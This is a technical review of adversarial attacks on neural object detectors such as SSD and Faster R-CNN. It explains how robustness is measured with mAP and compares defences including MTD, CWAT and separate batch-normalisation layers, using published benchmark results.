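# Architectural defences against adversarial attacks on object detectors, and the accuracy they still lose under attack

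## Object detectors, attacks on them, and how robustness is measured

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each one and labels it, for example as "dog" or "bus". Detectors are used in driver assistance, video surveillance and medical imaging. As with other neural networks, an attacker can make a detector fail by changing an image's pixels slightly, within a fixed limit. An image changed in this way is called adversarial, and one that nobody has tampered with is called clean.

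The usual remedy is adversarial training, which trains the detector on adversarial images. It tends to reduce accuracy on clean images considerably, so some designers have also changed the network. Several designs process clean and adversarial images with different weights (the numbers a network learns in training), while others constrain or randomise the weights. The best-known design, RobustDet, uses a small network to set the weights according to each image (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022, *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*). RobustDet is still trained on adversarial images. Its published accuracy under one attack was 41.5 out of 100, but this fell to 0.7 when Li, Chen and Hu (2023) changed only the attack's step size in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*.

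### What a detector outputs and how it learns

For each image, a detector returns a list of boxes. Each box has four numbers that give its position and size, and a probability for each class, including "background".

Most researchers in this field test their defences on the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD), which Liu, Anguelov and colleagues introduced in *SSD* (2015). SSD has one stage, so the image passes through the network once. The first part of the network, the backbone, turns the image into features, which are grids of numbers that record which patterns appear where. SSD's backbone is VGG16, a network built to classify whole images. Extra layers after the backbone produce progressively coarser grids. The head turns six of the grids into boxes and labels, using the fine grids for small objects and the coarse ones for large objects.

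Each cell of these grids has four or six default boxes of fixed shape, for a total of 8,732 in an image of 300 × 300 pixels. For each default box, the head outputs a score per class and four offsets that shift and stretch the box to fit the object. Nearly all of these boxes cover background or duplicate one another. The last step, non-maximum suppression, therefore keeps the highest-scoring box of a class and deletes the others that overlap it heavily.

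Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) has two stages. In the first, a region proposal network slides over the backbone's feature grid and, at each position, scores nine reference boxes for "objectness", the probability that a box contains any object. The second stage takes a few hundred of the best proposals, classifies the object in each and refines its box. Both stages use the same backbone features.

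Training needs a single number for how wrong the output is, and this number is the loss. SSD's loss has two parts:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\left(L_{cls} + L_{loc}\right)$$

Here N is the number of default boxes that match a true object, which for SSD usually means they overlap it by more than half. The classification loss $L_{cls}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The localisation loss $L_{loc}$ measures, for matched boxes only, how far the four numbers that define each predicted box are from the true ones. Faster R-CNN adds up the same two kinds of loss, once for its proposals and once for its final boxes.

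### Mean average precision

Scoring a detector starts with measuring how much a predicted box overlaps a true one. The measure, intersection over union (IoU), is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. On PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 object classes, a detection counts as correct if its IoU reaches 0.5. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective on the competition behind the benchmark, describes how the scorer matches detections to objects. The scorer takes detections from most to least confident and counts a second box on an already matched object as false.

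Suppose the test images contain three dogs and a detector returns five "dog" boxes.

| Rank | Where the box lies | IoU | Verdict at 0.5 | Precision so far | Dogs found so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First dog | 0.92 | Correct | 1/1 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | Second dog | 0.72 | Correct | 2/2 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | First dog again | 0.65 | False | 2/3 | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | Third dog | 0.58 | Correct | 3/4 | 3 of 3 |
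| 5 | A cushion | 0 | False | 3/5 | 3 of 3 |

Precision at a given rank is the share of boxes up to that rank that are correct. Average precision (AP) for the class is the area under the curve of precision against the fraction of dogs found. In this example, AP is the mean of the precisions at the three correct boxes, (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3, or 91.7 on a scale of 100. Some official scoring scripts sample the curve at fixed points, which shifts the result a little. Suppose an attack puts a false box at the top of the list, moves the first two dogs to ranks 2 and 5, and hides the third. AP drops to (1/2 + 2/5 + 0) / 3, or 30.0. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes, and mAP@50 is mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

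MS-COCO, a harder benchmark with 80 classes, has a stricter headline score, which averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. For the five boxes in the table, AP stays at 91.7 at the two lowest thresholds. It falls to 66.7 at the next three, where the third dog's box no longer qualifies, then to 33.3 at the next four and 0 at the last. The same detections therefore score 51.7 on MS-COCO's measure, compared with 91.7 at a threshold of 0.50 alone.

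Real detectors show the same effect. An SSD that Liu and colleagues trained with extra data augmentation scored 77.2 on VOC at an overlap of 0.5. On COCO, the same design scored 43.1 at 0.5 and 25.1 averaged over the ten overlaps. The harder dataset accounts for the drop from 77.2 to 43.1, and the scoring rule alone accounts for the further drop to 25.1. A robust score of 20 on COCO is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scoring rule was used. Dong and colleagues used the single threshold of 0.5 on both datasets, and Li and colleagues reported both scores on COCO.

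### Adversarial images

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on given images. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss:

$$x_{adv} = \arg\max_{x'} \; L(f(x';\theta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \;\; x' \in [0,255]^n$$

Here x is the clean image, f is the detector with weights θ, and y is the true boxes and labels. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. The symbol ℓ∞ means the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so at ε = 8 a value of 100 may change to any value from 92 to 108.

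Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as a repeated update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves each value by the step size α in that direction. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the allowed range S around the original. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel value that starts at 100 and keeps rising reaches 108 after four steps and stays there, unless the gradient changes sign and brings it back to 106. Attackers commonly run around 20 steps.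 The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε. The choice of α can decide whether an attack breaks a defence.

Different choices of loss give different attacks. The classification attack ($A_{cls}$) applies PGD to the labelling loss alone, and the localisation attack ($A_{loc}$, or $A_{reg}$ in some papers) applies it to the box-position loss alone. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) introduces the class-wise attack (CWA), which averages the loss within each class before averaging across classes. In a street scene with nine people and one dog, the dog supplies roughly a tenth of an ordinary loss but half of the class-wise one. Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) picks a wrong label for every object and alters the image until no object keeps its correct label or it reaches a limit, typically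 150 rounds. TOG is a family of attacks, each designed to make real objects vanish, make false ones appear, or change labels.

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) attacked a standard detector through its classification loss and its localisation loss in turn, and each attack harmed both the labels and the boxes. They attribute this to the shared backbone, where damage to the features affects both tasks, and to non-maximum suppression, which uses both class scores and box positions to choose which boxes to keep.

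All of these attacks use the detector's gradients, so they assume the attacker has a copy of the network. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rates attacks without such access as the hardest to carry out. Defences still have to withstand attackers who know how they work, since a defence that relies on secrecy fails once its design is known. An adaptive attack is made with full knowledge of the defence and targets the whole defended system, including any added discriminator or filter.

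Most of the VOC results use an attack budget of ε = 8 under ℓ∞. Zhang and Wang chose this budget because it gives a strong attack while the image still resembles the original, though they noted that the changes are noticeable but not severe. A budget of 2 was enough to reduce their undefended SSD from about 72 mAP to about 4.

Some researchers instead limit the Euclidean length (ℓ2) of the whole perturbation. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) does so because its detector limits how strongly the output can react to a change of a given ℓ2 length. One of its illustrations uses an ℓ2 budget of 2, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A colour image of 300 × 300 pixels has 270,000 values, so this budget, spread evenly, moves each value by about 1 step out of 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 allows 8 steps in every value, which amounts to an ℓ2 length of about 16. The ℓ2 budget, however, lets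 an attacker turn four values from black to white, which the ℓ∞ budget does not allow. Since each budget permits changes that the other rules out, robust scores under the two should not be ranked together.

Without a defence, detectors collapse under nearly any of these attacks. Three groups measured standard detectors on the VOC 2007 test set at ε = 8 under ℓ∞:

| Undefended detector | Clean mAP | Classification attack | Localisation attack | CWA | DAG |
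|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, Dong and colleagues | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| SSD, Zhang and Wang | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | – | 0.3 |
| SSD, Li and colleagues | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 | – |
| Faster R-CNN, Li and colleagues | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | – |

Most of what follows uses the first row as its baseline, where the score falls from 77.5 to 1.8 under the classification attack. The most damaging attack differs between rows. Zhang and Wang's SSD lost all its accuracy under the localisation attack, while the other two SSDs kept slightly more accuracy under that attack than under the classification attack. Zhang and Wang's model was trained differently and kept the batch normalisation layers that Dong and colleagues removed. The difference matters little in practice at scores this low, but it is a reason not to judge a detector by one attack.

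### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training its general form, a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most for each training image. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, the trainer alternates between the two for each batch, attacking the current network with PGD or a substitute that needs less compute, then updating the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. For a detector, L is the detection loss, which covers both labels and box positions.

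Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, because a 20-step attack needs 20 extra forward and backward passes through the network before each update. Lébé and colleagues also point out that the resulting robustness may not carry over to an attack, budget or detector other than the one used in training.

In experiments on image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues found that a network needed considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images correctly. If that holds for detectors too, a network of ordinary size has to give up some accuracy when it learns both clean and attacked images with one set of weights. It is then natural to try adding weights reserved for one kind of image.

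### Measuring a defence

Robust mAP is the mAP on adversarial images made by a stated attack at a stated budget. Three quantities put it in relation to clean accuracy:

- The mAP gap is clean mAP minus robust mAP of the same model. For the undefended SSD of Dong and colleagues under the classification attack it is 77.5 − 1.8 = 75.7 points.
- The retained fraction is robust mAP divided by clean mAP, here 2.3%.
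- The clean cost is the clean mAP lost by adding the defence: the undefended detector's clean score minus the defended one's.

The gap between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack is the most natural measure of what a defence has failed to recover. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), for instance, uses it to conclude that RobustDet does not fully restore the lost accuracy. But the gap alone can make a poor detector look good. Zhang and Wang trained SSDs with different backbones on COCO and tested them with RAP, an attack that combines both kinds of loss. With VGG16, the detector scored 27.8 on clean images and 16.5 under attack, a gap of 11.3 points. With ResNet50, it scored 18.0 and 16.4, a gap of 1.6 points. The ResNet50 detector retains 91% of its accuracy, against 59% for VGG16, but it is no more accurate under attack and much less accurate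 on clean images.

The gap also depends on the scoring rule. One Faster R-CNN that Li and colleagues trained adversarially on COCO had a gap of 22.6 points at an overlap threshold of 0.5 (41.2 clean, 18.6 under attack) and 13.8 points when averaged over the ten thresholds (24.4 clean, 10.6 under attack). The fraction of clean accuracy retained under attack was similar, at 45% and 43%, so it is the safer figure for comparing results across the two scoring rules, at least in this case.

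The measured loss of accuracy on clean images depends on the choice of baseline. The three undefended SSDs in the table above score 72.1, 76.2 and 77.5, so a defended SSD with a clean score of 70 would have lost 2.1, 6.2 or 7.5 points. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes a thorough comparison of published defences as nearly impossible, since papers differ in their datasets, their metrics and how they limit the perturbation.

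Even when two papers agree on all of that, their robust mAP scores may overstate robustness. Users of a detector would like to know its worst-case mAP, the lowest score that any allowed perturbation of the test images could produce. An attack tries only some of these perturbations, so the robust mAP it gives is an upper bound on the worst-case mAP. The measured gap between clean and robust mAP is therefore a lower bound on the true gap between clean and worst-case mAP.

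The bound can be loose for two reasons. First, PGD follows the local slope of the loss and can stall far from the maximum. Second, PGD maximises a loss, but the score is mAP, which depends on rankings, thresholds and non-maximum suppression, so the perturbation that raises the loss most may not be the one that lowers mAP most. In the first row of the table, the classification attack alone shows that the SSD's worst-case mAP is at most 1.8, and CWA tightens that bound to 1.2.

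Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that the bound is not very loose in general. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do significantly better. But they also wrote that "we can never be certain" that an attack has found the most harmful example. Their networks were small-image classifiers with fixed weights, so the conjecture should be less reliable for a detector whose weights change with the input.

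A low robust mAP therefore shows that a detector is vulnerable, because anyone can check the damaging images, but a high one may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack. Only a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical proof, could put a lower bound on worst-case mAP. Li and colleagues found in 2023 that certified methods for object detectors worked only against tiny perturbations, and Lébé and colleagues still considered them to be at an early stage in 2026.

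## Adversarial training of SSD: the MTD and CWAT methods

Before RobustDet, the main defences for detectors changed only how adversarial training images were chosen, not the network itself. Zhang and Wang proposed MTD (for "multi-task domain") in 2019, and Chen and colleagues proposed class-wise adversarial training (CWAT) in 2021. With either method, SSD becomes far more accurate under attack but loses much of its accuracy on clean images. Dong and colleagues gave that loss as their reason for changing the architecture.

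### MTD: choosing between two attacks

A detector's loss is the sum of a classification loss and a localisation loss, and the gradients of the two can have opposite signs. Suppose that at one pixel value the classification gradient is +0.2 and the localisation gradient is −0.3. The sum is −0.1, so PGD lowers the value, which increases the localisation loss but reduces the classification loss. Over a whole image, an attack on the summed loss will include many changes that help the detector with one of its two tasks.

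To see how common such disagreement is, Zhang and Wang plotted the gradients of an SSD's two losses against each other, value by value. The points did not lie along the diagonal, as they would have if the gradients agreed. The gradients also differed in size, so the larger one can dominate their sum. They then attacked a single image many times from random starting points, using one loss or the other, and mapped the results in two dimensions. The two groups of adversarial images overlapped in part, but each also covered regions that the other did not, so attacking one loss only partly substitutes for attacking the other.

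MTD avoids the conflict by never adding the two gradients together when it makes an adversarial image:

$$\min_\theta \left[\max_{x' \in S_{cls} \cup S_{loc}} L(f(x';\theta),\, y)\right]$$

Here $S_{cls}$ contains the allowed images that maximise the classification loss alone, and $S_{loc}$ those that maximise the localisation loss alone. For each training image, the procedure is:

1. Move the image to a random point within the budget.
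2. From that point, take one step of size ε that raises the classification loss and, separately, one that raises the localisation loss. Clip both results to the budget.
3. Compute the total loss L on both images and keep the one with the higher total.
4. Update the weights on the images kept.

If the first attack produces a classification loss of 5 and a localisation loss of 1, and the second produces 3 and 2.5, the trainer keeps the first image because its total loss is higher (6 versus 5.5).

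There is something odd about this formula. The set $S_{cls} \cup S_{loc}$ is only a small part of what the budget allows, so the maximum over it cannot exceed the maximum over all allowed images. With a perfect attack, MTD would train on images no harder than those of ordinary adversarial training, and probably easier. The argument for MTD is that real attacks are imperfect and that conflicting gradients make them worse, which only an experiment can confirm. Zhang and Wang trained SSDs on different kinds of adversarial image and tested them on VOC at ε = 8:

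| Images used in training | Clean mAP | Classification attack | Localisation attack | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Classification attack only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 |
| Localisation attack only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| Attack on the summed loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 |

Of the four defended detectors, the one trained on the summed loss scored lowest both on clean images and under the classification attack, as expected if the gradients conflict. Compared with training on the classification attack alone, MTD gained 7.3 points under that attack and 1.3 on clean images, but nothing under the localisation attack. However, when Li and colleagues later retrained SSDs from a common starting point, the summed loss did about as well as MTD. The conflict between gradients may therefore matter less than it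 appears from this table.

MTD also works on other detectors. Under DAG, it raised the mAP of YOLOv3, another one-stage detector, from 0.1 to 27.6. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) builds on MTD by combining it with knowledge of how objects give off heat.

### CWAT: spreading the attack over all the objects

Chen and colleagues objected that an image made to raise only one of the two losses may leave the other task largely unharmed, so they went back to attacking both losses at once. When they attacked an undefended SSD through its total loss, it still detected some objects in the image. They attributed this to imbalances between objects and between classes.

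The imbalance between objects arises because the classification loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero, so an attack can keep raising the total loss by targeting an object that the detector already misclassifies. CWAT therefore clips each object's losses at a threshold β, which Chen and colleagues set to 6. A classification loss of 6 corresponds to a probability of about 0.25% for the correct class. Below that probability, the object's classification loss stops contributing to the gradient, and the attack moves on to other objects.

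For the imbalance between classes, CWAT trains on images made with the class-wise attack, CWA. Its full loss, including the clipping, is:

$$L_{CWA} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\;\frac{1}{|B_c|}\sum_{k \in B_c}\Big[\min(l_{cls}^{(k)},\beta) + \min(l_{loc}^{(k)},\beta)\Big]$$

C is the number of classes in the image, $B_c$ is the set of default boxes matched to objects of class c, $|B_c|$ is the size of that set, and $l_{cls}^{(k)}$ and $l_{loc}^{(k)}$ are the two losses for box k. The inner average runs over boxes, and a large object matches more of them, so the weighting corrects for the size of objects as well as their number. If a bus matches 30 default boxes, a bottle matches 2, and every box has the same loss, the bottle contributes about 6% of the ordinary loss and 50% of the class-wise one. The weighting does not correct for size differences within a class, such as between a small bottle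 and a large one. If the image contains only one class, the formula reduces to the ordinary average with clipping.

The class-wise loss is used only to make the perturbation. The weights are still trained on the ordinary detection loss.

To save time, Chen and colleagues used "free" adversarial training, which trains on each batch several times in a row (four in their case). Each repeat improves the perturbation by one step and updates the weights. They counted 2 backward passes per update, compared with 23 for MTD with 10-step attacks, and measured a 3.19-fold speed-up. But Zhang and Wang's original MTD takes only one step per loss, which needs 5 backward passes by the same count, so the time saving over it is probably smaller.

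On VOC, CWAT scored 51.3 on clean images and 22.4 under a 10-step classification attack. That is 3.3 points above MTD's published clean score and 6.7 points below its published robust score. Chen and colleagues compared CWAT mainly with their own version of MTD, because they had no official code and Zhang and Wang had not stated the number of attack steps. Their version was much weaker than the original under the classification attack, at 22.1 compared with 29.1. Their results on both datasets, at an overlap threshold of 0.5, were:

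| Training method | VOC clean | VOC classification attack | VOC CWA | COCO clean | COCO classification attack | COCO CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 45.1 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| MTD, Chen and colleagues' version | 46.6 | 22.1 | 18.2 | 24.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Clipping without class weights | 51.8 | 22.9 | 20.3 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| CWAT | 51.3 | 22.4 | 19.9 | 23.7 | 14.2 | 9.2 |

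The last two rows show that the class weights gained 4.2 points under the classification attack on COCO but lost half a point on VOC. Chen and colleagues explain that most VOC photographs contain few objects and few classes, so there is little imbalance to correct. The weights also did not make robustness more even across the VOC classes. Under CWA, the average precision of the CWAT detector ranged from 3.3 for cows to 43.5 for cars, a slightly wider spread than without the weights (5.8 to 42.5).

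### How much of the clean cost came from the method

Dong and colleagues compared the published scores with their own undefended SSD, which had a clean mAP of 77.5. Against that baseline, clean mAP was 30.8 points lower with adversarial training on the classification attack alone, 29.5 lower with MTD and 26.2 lower with CWAT. They noted that robust image classifiers usually lose much less accuracy, and argued that a detector with one set of weights has difficulty learning from clean and adversarial images together.

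Part of the loss of nearly 30 points comes from the choice of baseline. Compared with the undefended SSDs that the two groups trained themselves, MTD loses 24.1 points of clean accuracy and CWAT loses 23.9. About 5 of MTD's 29.5 points therefore come from the difference between two undefended detectors, not from adversarial training.

The training set-ups also differed. Zhang and Wang started from random weights and trained only on adversarial images, whereas the code Dong, Wei and Lin released for RobustDet starts from an SSD already trained to detect objects in clean images. Comparing MTD's 48.0 with RobustDet's clean score therefore mixes the effects of architecture and starting weights.

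Another difference was batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales each feature to a standard mean and spread across a batch of images. Zhang and Wang kept these layers, which made sense for a network trained from random weights. *ScratchDet* (2018) reports that an SSD trained from random weights on clean VOC images scored 67.6 without batch normalisation and 78.7 with it. With pretrained weights, the layers added only 1.0 point.

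Dong and colleagues left out the batch normalization layers because of their effect on robustness. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) found in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* that these layers make a network rely more on patterns that predict the class well but are easily changed by a small perturbation. This raises accuracy on clean images and lowers it under attack.

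In 2026 Lébé and colleagues trained two versions of an SSD with MTD. The first followed the original procedure, with batch normalisation. The second had no batch normalisation, and they replaced the original stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each weight's updates.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Classification attack | Localisation attack | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
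| Undefended SSD | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| MTD with batch normalisation | 46.6 | 7.5 | 24.9 | 11.1 |
| MTD without batch normalisation, with Adam | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 |

The change of set-up cut the loss of clean accuracy from 32.1 points to 14.6, and the detector also became more robust to all three attacks. Because two changes were made together, it is unclear how much each contributed. The findings of Benz and colleagues do not explain the result, since they suggest that clean accuracy should fall without batch normalisation, and here it rose by 17.5 points. But batch normalisation is not always harmful in adversarial training. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, gave an image classifier trained on clean images some robustness by adversarially training only its batch normalisation layers.

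Subtracting those 17.5 points from the original 29.5 would be wrong because the attack budgets differ. Lébé and colleagues trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1 and tested with one of 5, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 8 allows an ℓ2 length of about 16. Training on milder attacks should usually reduce clean accuracy less. The comparison between their two versions is still fair, because both used the same budgets, and it shows that the set-up alone can change MTD's clean score substantially.

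Li and colleagues provide a better estimate of the loss in clean accuracy at the original budget of ε = 8. They started every SSD from a detector trained on clean VOC images, which scored 76.2 undefended. After adversarial training, the clean score was 55.3 with MTD, 54.2 with CWAT and 54.8 with the summed loss, a drop of 20.9 to 22.0 points that varied little among the three training attacks.

The starting weights mattered much more in their experiments on Faster R-CNN. After adversarial training with SGD, the detector scored 44.6 on clean images when its backbone had been trained only to classify clean images, and 58.5 when the backbone came from a detector trained on clean VOC images. Switching from SGD to AdamW, a variant of Adam, raised the lower score by 3.8 points and reduced the higher one by 4.3.

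The clipping threshold can also have a large effect on the clean score. In a variant of CWAT that clips the two total losses instead of each object's losses, Chen and colleagues got a clean score of 53.5 with a threshold of 2 and 34.3 with a threshold of 8. The scores under the classification attack were almost the same, at 19.1 and 20.4.

At ε = 8, adversarial training probably lowers SSD's clean accuracy by closer to 20 points than 30, and the rest of MTD's published loss is due to the baseline and the set-up. A better starting point, such as an adversarially trained backbone, can reduce the loss further without changing the architecture.

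## Separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images

Before RobustDet, several groups used different weights for clean and adversarial images, but only in the batch normalisation layers. These layers hold a tiny share of a network's weights, yet switching from one set to the other can raise accuracy under attack from almost zero to about 50%. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which give each image a single label, so scores in this section are the percentage of images labelled correctly unless marked as mAP.

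### What goes wrong in a mixed batch

A batch normalisation layer transforms each feature x as follows:

$$y = s\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + b$$

The layer subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ, then multiplies by a scale s and adds an offset b. The network learns s and b like its other weights. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch. At test time, the layer uses running averages of μ and σ from training, so that the result for one image does not depend on which other images arrive with it.

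This works well if all the images in a batch have similar features. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, but mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on adversarial ones. A batch with half of each has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.66. After normalisation, the clean images have mean −0.30 and standard deviation 0.60, and the adversarial images have mean 0.30 and standard deviation 1.21. Neither group has the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 that the layer is supposed to produce.

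Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, proposed this explanation for an odd result on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a deep classifier, ResNet-152, on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images with a budget of ε = 16. It scored 20.9 under a 2,000-step PGD attack. When they removed the clean images from training, the score rose to 39.2, so the clean images had apparently made the network much less robust.

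### Mixture batch normalisation

Xie and Yuille's remedy, mixture batch normalisation, keeps two sets of normalisation layers and shares all other weights. Each training step works as follows:

1. Make an adversarial copy of a batch of clean images.
2. Pass the clean batch through the network with the clean set of normalisation layers.
3. Pass the adversarial batch through the same network with the adversarial set.
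4. Average the two losses and update the weights.

Each set therefore collects its own statistics and learns its own scales and offsets. At test time, Xie and Yuille used one set for all images, then repeated the test with the other:

| Training images | Normalisation layers used in the test | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Single set | 78.9 | – |
| Adversarial | Single set | 62.3 | 39.2 |
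| Both | Single set | – | 20.9 |
| Both | Clean set | 79.3 | – |
| Both | Adversarial set | 64.4 | 38.3 |

The method in effect trains two classifiers that share nearly all their weights. With the clean normalisation layers, the network is about as accurate on clean images as one trained only on them. With the adversarial layers, it is about as robust as one trained only on adversarial images, but its clean accuracy is only 2.1 points higher than that network's, so the usual loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training remains.

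The shared weights still have to learn from adversarial images. Xie and Yuille took a network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its normalisation layers on clean ones, which raised its clean accuracy from 62.3% to about 73%. When they instead retrained the normalisation layers of a clean-trained network on adversarial images, its accuracy under attack was 0%. Walter and colleagues did get some robustness this way, but separate normalisation layers still seem to supplement adversarial training rather than replace it.

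### Whether the statistics are to blame

The two sets differ in their statistics (μ and σ) and in their learned scales and offsets (s and b). Xie and Yuille attributed the benefit to the statistics. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained every network on both clean and adversarial images at ε = 8, then tested the networks with 10-step PGD and with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks that needs no hand-set step size.

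| Statistics | Scale and offset | Set used in the test | Clean images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | – | 88.06 | 49.75 | 7.03 |
| Separate | Separate | Adversarial | 82.77 | 51.33 | 46.19 |
| Separate | Separate | Clean | 94.91 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Shared | Separate | Adversarial | 81.86 | 50.99 | 44.63 |
| Shared | Separate | Clean | 94.74 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Separate | Shared | Adversarial | 85.49 | 49.39 | 42.96 |
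| Separate | Shared | Clean | 89.22 | 49.48 | 42.95 |

Separate scales and offsets reached 44.63 under AutoAttack, close to the 46.19 of full separation, even though the statistics came from mixed batches. Separate statistics alone also did well at this budget, but at ε = 16 they reached only 10.64 under AutoAttack, compared with 23.43 for separate scales and offsets and 23.14 for full separation.

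Zhang and colleagues also found that the statistics of clean and adversarial images differ less than they had appeared to. Xie and Yuille had compared running averages from the two sets of layers, but each set has its own scales and offsets, which also affect the features that reach later layers. When Zhang and colleagues used the same scales and offsets for both kinds of image, the statistics were similar. Swapping the statistics in training, so that adversarial images were normalised with those of clean images and vice versa, barely changed robustness (31.25 under PGD at ε = 16, compared with 31.67 without the swap).

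*Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) had reached a similar conclusion on ImageNet at ε = 4. Its classifier lost almost all its robustness when clean and adversarial images shared every weight, but kept it when only the scales and offsets were separate. The same happened with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image and so cannot mix those of clean and adversarial images. This suggests that mixed statistics were not the cause. Xie and Yuille, however, had found that group normalisation did solve the problem, with scores of 67.5 on clean images and 39.0 under attack.

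Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the attack used. Xie and Yuille's attack was targeted, pushing each image towards one randomly chosen wrong class. An untargeted attack is harder to withstand because it succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class. The network in the first row of the table looks robust under PGD, scoring 49.75, but scores only 7.03 under AutoAttack.

So mixed statistics probably explain only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that accuracy on clean images and robustness are two tasks, and that the network benefits from reserving some weights for each. If so, the reserved weights need not be in normalisation layers, which matters for detectors that have none, such as Dong and colleagues' SSD.

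### AdvProp: adversarial images as extra training data

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used the same two sets of layers for a different purpose. Their method, AdvProp, treats adversarial images as extra training data that can make a classifier more accurate on ordinary photographs. It has a main set of normalisation layers for clean images and an auxiliary set for adversarial ones. For each clean batch, training proceeds as follows:

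1. Attack the network with its auxiliary layers in place to make the adversarial batch.
2. Compute the loss on the clean batch with the main layers.
3. Compute the loss on the adversarial batch with the auxiliary layers.
4. Add the losses and update all the weights.

After training, the auxiliary layers are discarded and every test image goes through the main ones. The attacks are mild, with budgets from 1 to 4 in most experiments.

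On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large classifier, from 84.5% to 85.2%. The benefit of separate normalisation layers was clearer on ResNet-152. Ordinary adversarial training on clean and adversarial images lowered that model's accuracy from 79.0% to 77.0%, while AdvProp raised it from 79.0% to 79.8%.

Xie and colleagues also ran clean images through the auxiliary layers to see how far the two sets of layers had diverged. EfficientNet-B7 scored 83.3 with the auxiliary layers and 85.2 with the main ones, a difference of 1.9 points. The smallest network, B0, scored 73.7 and 77.1, a difference of 3.4 points. They concluded that larger networks can represent clean and adversarial images more similarly and so need separate layers less. This fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that robustness takes extra capacity, though the perturbation budget here was only 4.

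AdvProp discards the normalisation layers that processed adversarial images, so its gains should not be taken as evidence of robustness. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the network had almost no robustness when it used the clean-image normalisation layers.

### The detector version

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) adapted AdvProp to object detectors in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who proposed CWAT.) They first fine-tuned an AdvProp-trained backbone for detection on clean images. This lost most of the benefit, so they used adversarial images during fine-tuning instead.

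Their method, Det-AdvProp, uses the auxiliary layers to make adversarial images and MTD's rule to choose between a classification attack and a localisation attack. Unlike MTD, it also trains on the clean image, which passes through the main layers. As in AdvProp, only the main layers remain after training, so the detector is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

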